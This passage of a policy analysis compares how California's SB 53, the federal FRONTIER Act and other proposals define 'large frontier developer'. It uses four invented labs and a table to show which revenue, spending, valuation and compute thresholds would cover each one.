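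Changing "both" to "either" in the FRONTIER Act would work less well, because its revenue threshold is low. A small company that had trained one frontier model cheaply would count as large once it had earned more than $50 million over three years. Congress could close the remaining part of the "Ilya loophole" more precisely by deleting the revenue condition and keeping the spending condition.

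## How do the tests compare when applied to the same labs?

The state laws would not impose their heavier duties on any of the four invented labs, even though two have trained frontier models and spent more than $1 billion each. A spending test would cover those two. None of the tests based on a company's size clearly covers a smaller lab whose model is just as capable but took less computing power to train. California has an early chance to reconsider its test because state law requires a review by January 1, 2027.

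### California's yearly review

California's Department of Technology must review the definitions in SB 53 every year and recommend any changes to the legislature. The statute, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, gives an aim for each definition, and the aim for "large frontier developer" is that it "applies to well-resourced frontier developers".

The department must weigh the three practical criteria from the July 2025 draft: early determination, simplicity and verifiability by outsiders. It must also consider public comments and similar federal or international thresholds. If Congress adopts a definition, California's should match it as far as the purposes of SB 53 allow. Matching could be awkward if the FRONTIER Act passes, because its revenue condition exempts some very well-resourced labs.

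The California Department of Technology accepted comments until the end of May 2026 and said it might publish them with the senders' names. It does not seem to have published any comments or a draft by early December. On August 7, the state's listing, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed no report filed.

The department can only recommend changes. An earlier version of SB 53 let the attorney general adjust the definition by regulation, but legislators removed that power in September 2025, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Even so, *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and colleagues (2026), lists the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risk for years.

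No measure meets every criterion. Private labs rarely publish their revenue or headcount, spending may include shared costs, valuation can change during a training run, and nobody can test a model's abilities before it exists.

The criteria also do not measure whether a test covers the right companies, so an arbitrary rule, such as one covering labs founded in even-numbered years, would do well on all three.

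### Four invented labs

- **Lab A** has 60 staff, no revenue and a $30 billion valuation. It has spent $1.6 billion over the past 36 months and plans to spend $1.1 billion this year. It trained its model with 2 × 10^26 operations.
- **Lab B** has 300 staff and a $12 billion valuation. Over 36 months it earned $80 million and spent $1.2 billion. It now spends $600 million a year and plans to continue at that rate. It trained its model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations.
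- **Lab C** has 3,000 staff, $2 billion in yearly revenue and a $20 billion valuation. It sells software built on other companies' models and has trained no large model itself.
- **Lab D** has 150 staff, $20 million in yearly revenue and a $1 billion valuation, and it spends $150 million a year. Its model is as capable as those of labs A and B but took only 6 × 10^25 operations to train.

Given California's stated aim, a good test would cover A and B and leave out C. Lab D is a harder case because "well-resourced" is vague. The lab could afford to comply, since the highest estimate of compliance costs given earlier, $1.5 million, is 1 percent of its yearly spending. If the purpose is to find dangerous models, the test should cover D too.

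Two proposals from 2026 combine several measures. *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, suggests covering developers that either spend at least $100 million within 12 months on computing to train frontier models or earn at least $500 million in annual revenue from AI products.

The other proposal is a California ballot initiative that Oldham (2026), in *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, submitted to the state's attorney general in January. Its scale test requires a company to meet at least two of six conditions:

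- a valuation above $10 billion, with AI a substantial part of the business;
- more than $1 billion raised for AI development;
- more than $500 million a year spent on AI research and development;
- more than $500 million a year in revenue from AI products;
- training with more than 10^26 operations;
- more than 500 employees working on AI.

The company must also do substantial AI research in California and control a model above a capability threshold, which a new state commission would set.

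The table shows which labs each test would cover. It assumes that all four labs are in California and have no affiliates, and that any waiting periods have passed. It also assumes that A, B and D spend their money on general-purpose AI and that C spends little on it. The $10 billion valuation threshold and the tests that use revenue or headcount alone are illustrations, not AI laws.

| Test | Lab A | Lab B | Lab C | Lab D |
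|---|---|---|---|---|
| State laws: more than 10^26 operations and $500 million in yearly revenue | No | No | No | No |
| More than $500 million in yearly revenue, with no compute condition | No | No | Yes | No |
| FRONTIER Act's "large" class: more than 10^26 operations, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending over 36 months | No | Yes | No | No |
| FRONTIER Act without the revenue condition | Yes | Yes | No | No |
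| Ball and Ramakrishnan: more than $1 billion in spending last year or planned this year | Yes | No | No | No |
| Ball's draft bill: $1 billion in spending within 36 months | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation: either condition | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear |
| Oldham: two of six conditions, plus capability | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| At least 250 staff, too many for an EU SME | No | Yes | Yes | No |
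| Valuation above $10 billion | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Valuation above $10 billion and more than 10^26 operations | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| German deal-value threshold of €400 million | Only if bought | Only if bought | Only if bought | Only if bought |
| More than 10^26 operations | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| More than 10^25 operations, as in the EU | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

### Why the tests make these errors

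Lab A has no sales, so lowering the states' revenue threshold would not bring it in unless legislators removed the threshold. Unless interest on A's cash counts as revenue, the FRONTIER Act's lower threshold would also leave it out. Only lab B would then have the heavier federal duties, although A has spent more and trained a larger model.

Lab B's revenue averages about $27 million a year, far below the state laws' threshold, so those laws don't cover it. Ball and Ramakrishnan's wording doesn't cover it either, because B never spends more than $1 billion in a single year.

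Lab C, like Ramp, is a false positive when a test measures only company size. Adding a compute threshold removes the error.

Lab D is the hardest to cover because it falls short on both compute and money. The Reason Foundation notes that the efficiency of training methods has often doubled every 16 months. At that rate, a developer using D's 6 × 10^25 operations could match a 10^26 model after about a year and lab A's model after a little over two years. Lowering only the FRONTIER Act's spending threshold would not cover D, which would still be below 10^26 operations.

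A compute threshold of 10^25 operations would cover lab D, but also models well behind the best, possibly including Inkling. In October 2026, the investor David Sacks objected to a draft federal bill with that threshold, writing that it would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). His worry is reasonable for startups that train their own models, since 10^25 operations cost only $14 million to $68 million at the chip prices used earlier, but it is exaggerated if it extends to companies like lab C, which only use other developers' models.

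Like Heim and Koessler, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) would use compute as a first filter. In its comments on California's expert report, LawAI calls capability evaluations "a particularly promising complement" to compute thresholds. California could, for example, ask every developer above 10^25 operations for test results and apply the heavier duties only to those with dangerous models. This rule would cover Lab D, but the lab could not know that before training, so the rule would do poorly on the first of California's practical criteria.

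### Requiring all conditions or any of them

Rules that require a developer to meet every condition tend to miss labs, while rules that require only one tend to include too many. If California covered any company with high revenue or a frontier model, it would cover lab C. If it kept the compute threshold as a requirement and let developers qualify by either revenue or spending, it would cover labs A and B but not C.

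For these four labs, the 10^26 threshold alone gives the same result. A size test is useful only if there are frontier developers that legislators want to spare, such as a startup that has spent $300 million in total, half of it on one training run. The expert report that Newsom commissioned warned about tests of company size and said that training compute may be the "most attractive option", according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025). LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) agrees, provided that lawmakers combine compute with other measures and can update the definition quickly.

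The either-or rule from Americans for Responsible Innovation covers lab A through its computing costs. On the earlier estimates, A's training run would have cost at least $280 million and B's at least $210 million. Lab D's would have cost $84 million at the lowest price and about $138 million at the next lowest. Even if D's model counts as a frontier model, whether the rule covers D could therefore depend on the price it paid for chips.

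Under Oldham's two-of-six test, a change in one number is less likely to move a company in or out of the law. Lab A meets four of the conditions: valuation, capital raised, spending and compute. If a market slump cut its valuation to $8 billion and the lab reduced its spending to $400 million a year, it would still meet the other two.

Some of the six conditions overlap. Thinking Machines met two of them with one funding round in July 2025, when it raised $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation. Without the initiative's capability requirement, the test could cover a lab that had just raised money and not yet trained a model.

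That requirement cannot bring lab D under the law, because D would also have to pass the scale test, and it seems to meet none of the six conditions. The initiative also does not count a model whose developer has released its weights under an unrestricted open license. A lab that released its only powerful model this way could therefore avoid the law, although it would first have to assess the risks of the release.

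The California research requirement creates another loophole for very small labs. A company meets it if its main AI research site is in the state or if it has at least 100 people working on frontier AI there. Lab A has only 60 staff, so it could escape the initiative's rules by moving its main research site to Nevada, even if most of its researchers stayed in California.

### Duties for every frontier developer

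Legislators could also make the size test less important by applying more duties to every developer above the compute threshold. The states already require incident reports from all of these developers. They could also require the confidential summaries of risk from internal use, which would give officials some information about lab A without making it hire an auditor.

State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Newsom signed in September, asked for advice on four possible changes to the law. They would affect lab A quite differently:

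- Independent verification organizations would work inside the labs of large frontier developers. Lab A would be exempt.
- Independent reviewers would check the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that developers file. Lab A has to file only a transparency report, and only if it deploys its model.
- Frontier models would need a "kill switch". This would apply to A because of its model, whatever its revenue.
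- Developers would have to report more kinds of loss of control. This would also apply to A, since every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents.

The state went further in November, when *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations for baseline standards that "all AI companies must follow", with independent testing during training, development and deployment. Applied literally, these standards would cover labs A, B and D before they had significant sales. But they would also cover thousands of harmless startups, so legislators would probably still want a threshold. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, which makes it harder to predict what legislators will do.

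A duty that applies to every frontier developer also creates more work as the number of developers grows. Epoch AI forecasts more than 200 models above 10^26 operations by 2030, which would mean far more reports than officials receive today. Incident reporting would be the easiest duty to keep for every developer, because a lab has little to do unless something goes wrong. Yearly audits are harder to justify for a developer whose model is well behind the best.

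### Designation by a regulator

A law could also let a regulator name individual developers that the ordinary thresholds miss. The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission a similar power over models. It can classify a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations as posing systemic risk if the model's capabilities or impact match those of models above that threshold. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists.

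American financial law has a closer precedent. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress allowed a council of regulators to designate individual financial firms for stricter supervision. The council designated the insurer MetLife in 2014, but MetLife sued, and a federal judge canceled the designation in 2016. An AI regulator with this power would need good evidence and a fair procedure, because a developer with billions of dollars could afford a long court case.

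Designation would leave a lab unsure of its status before training. It also gives officials room to favor one company over another. Legislators could limit both problems by requiring officials to publish the grounds for each designation and let the lab respond, and by making designations expire after a year unless renewed.

A more predictable option is to let an agency update the definition for everyone. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes how a legislature can write a general definition and let an agency issue a more detailed one. The agency could then lower the compute threshold when training became more efficient, but the new threshold would cover every developer above it, including those with weak models.

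Designation would work best for lab D, which has customers, because officials could buy access to its model and test it. They would have much more trouble designating lab A, which has sold nothing. Officials might not know that A's model existed unless the law already required A to report its spending or training compute.
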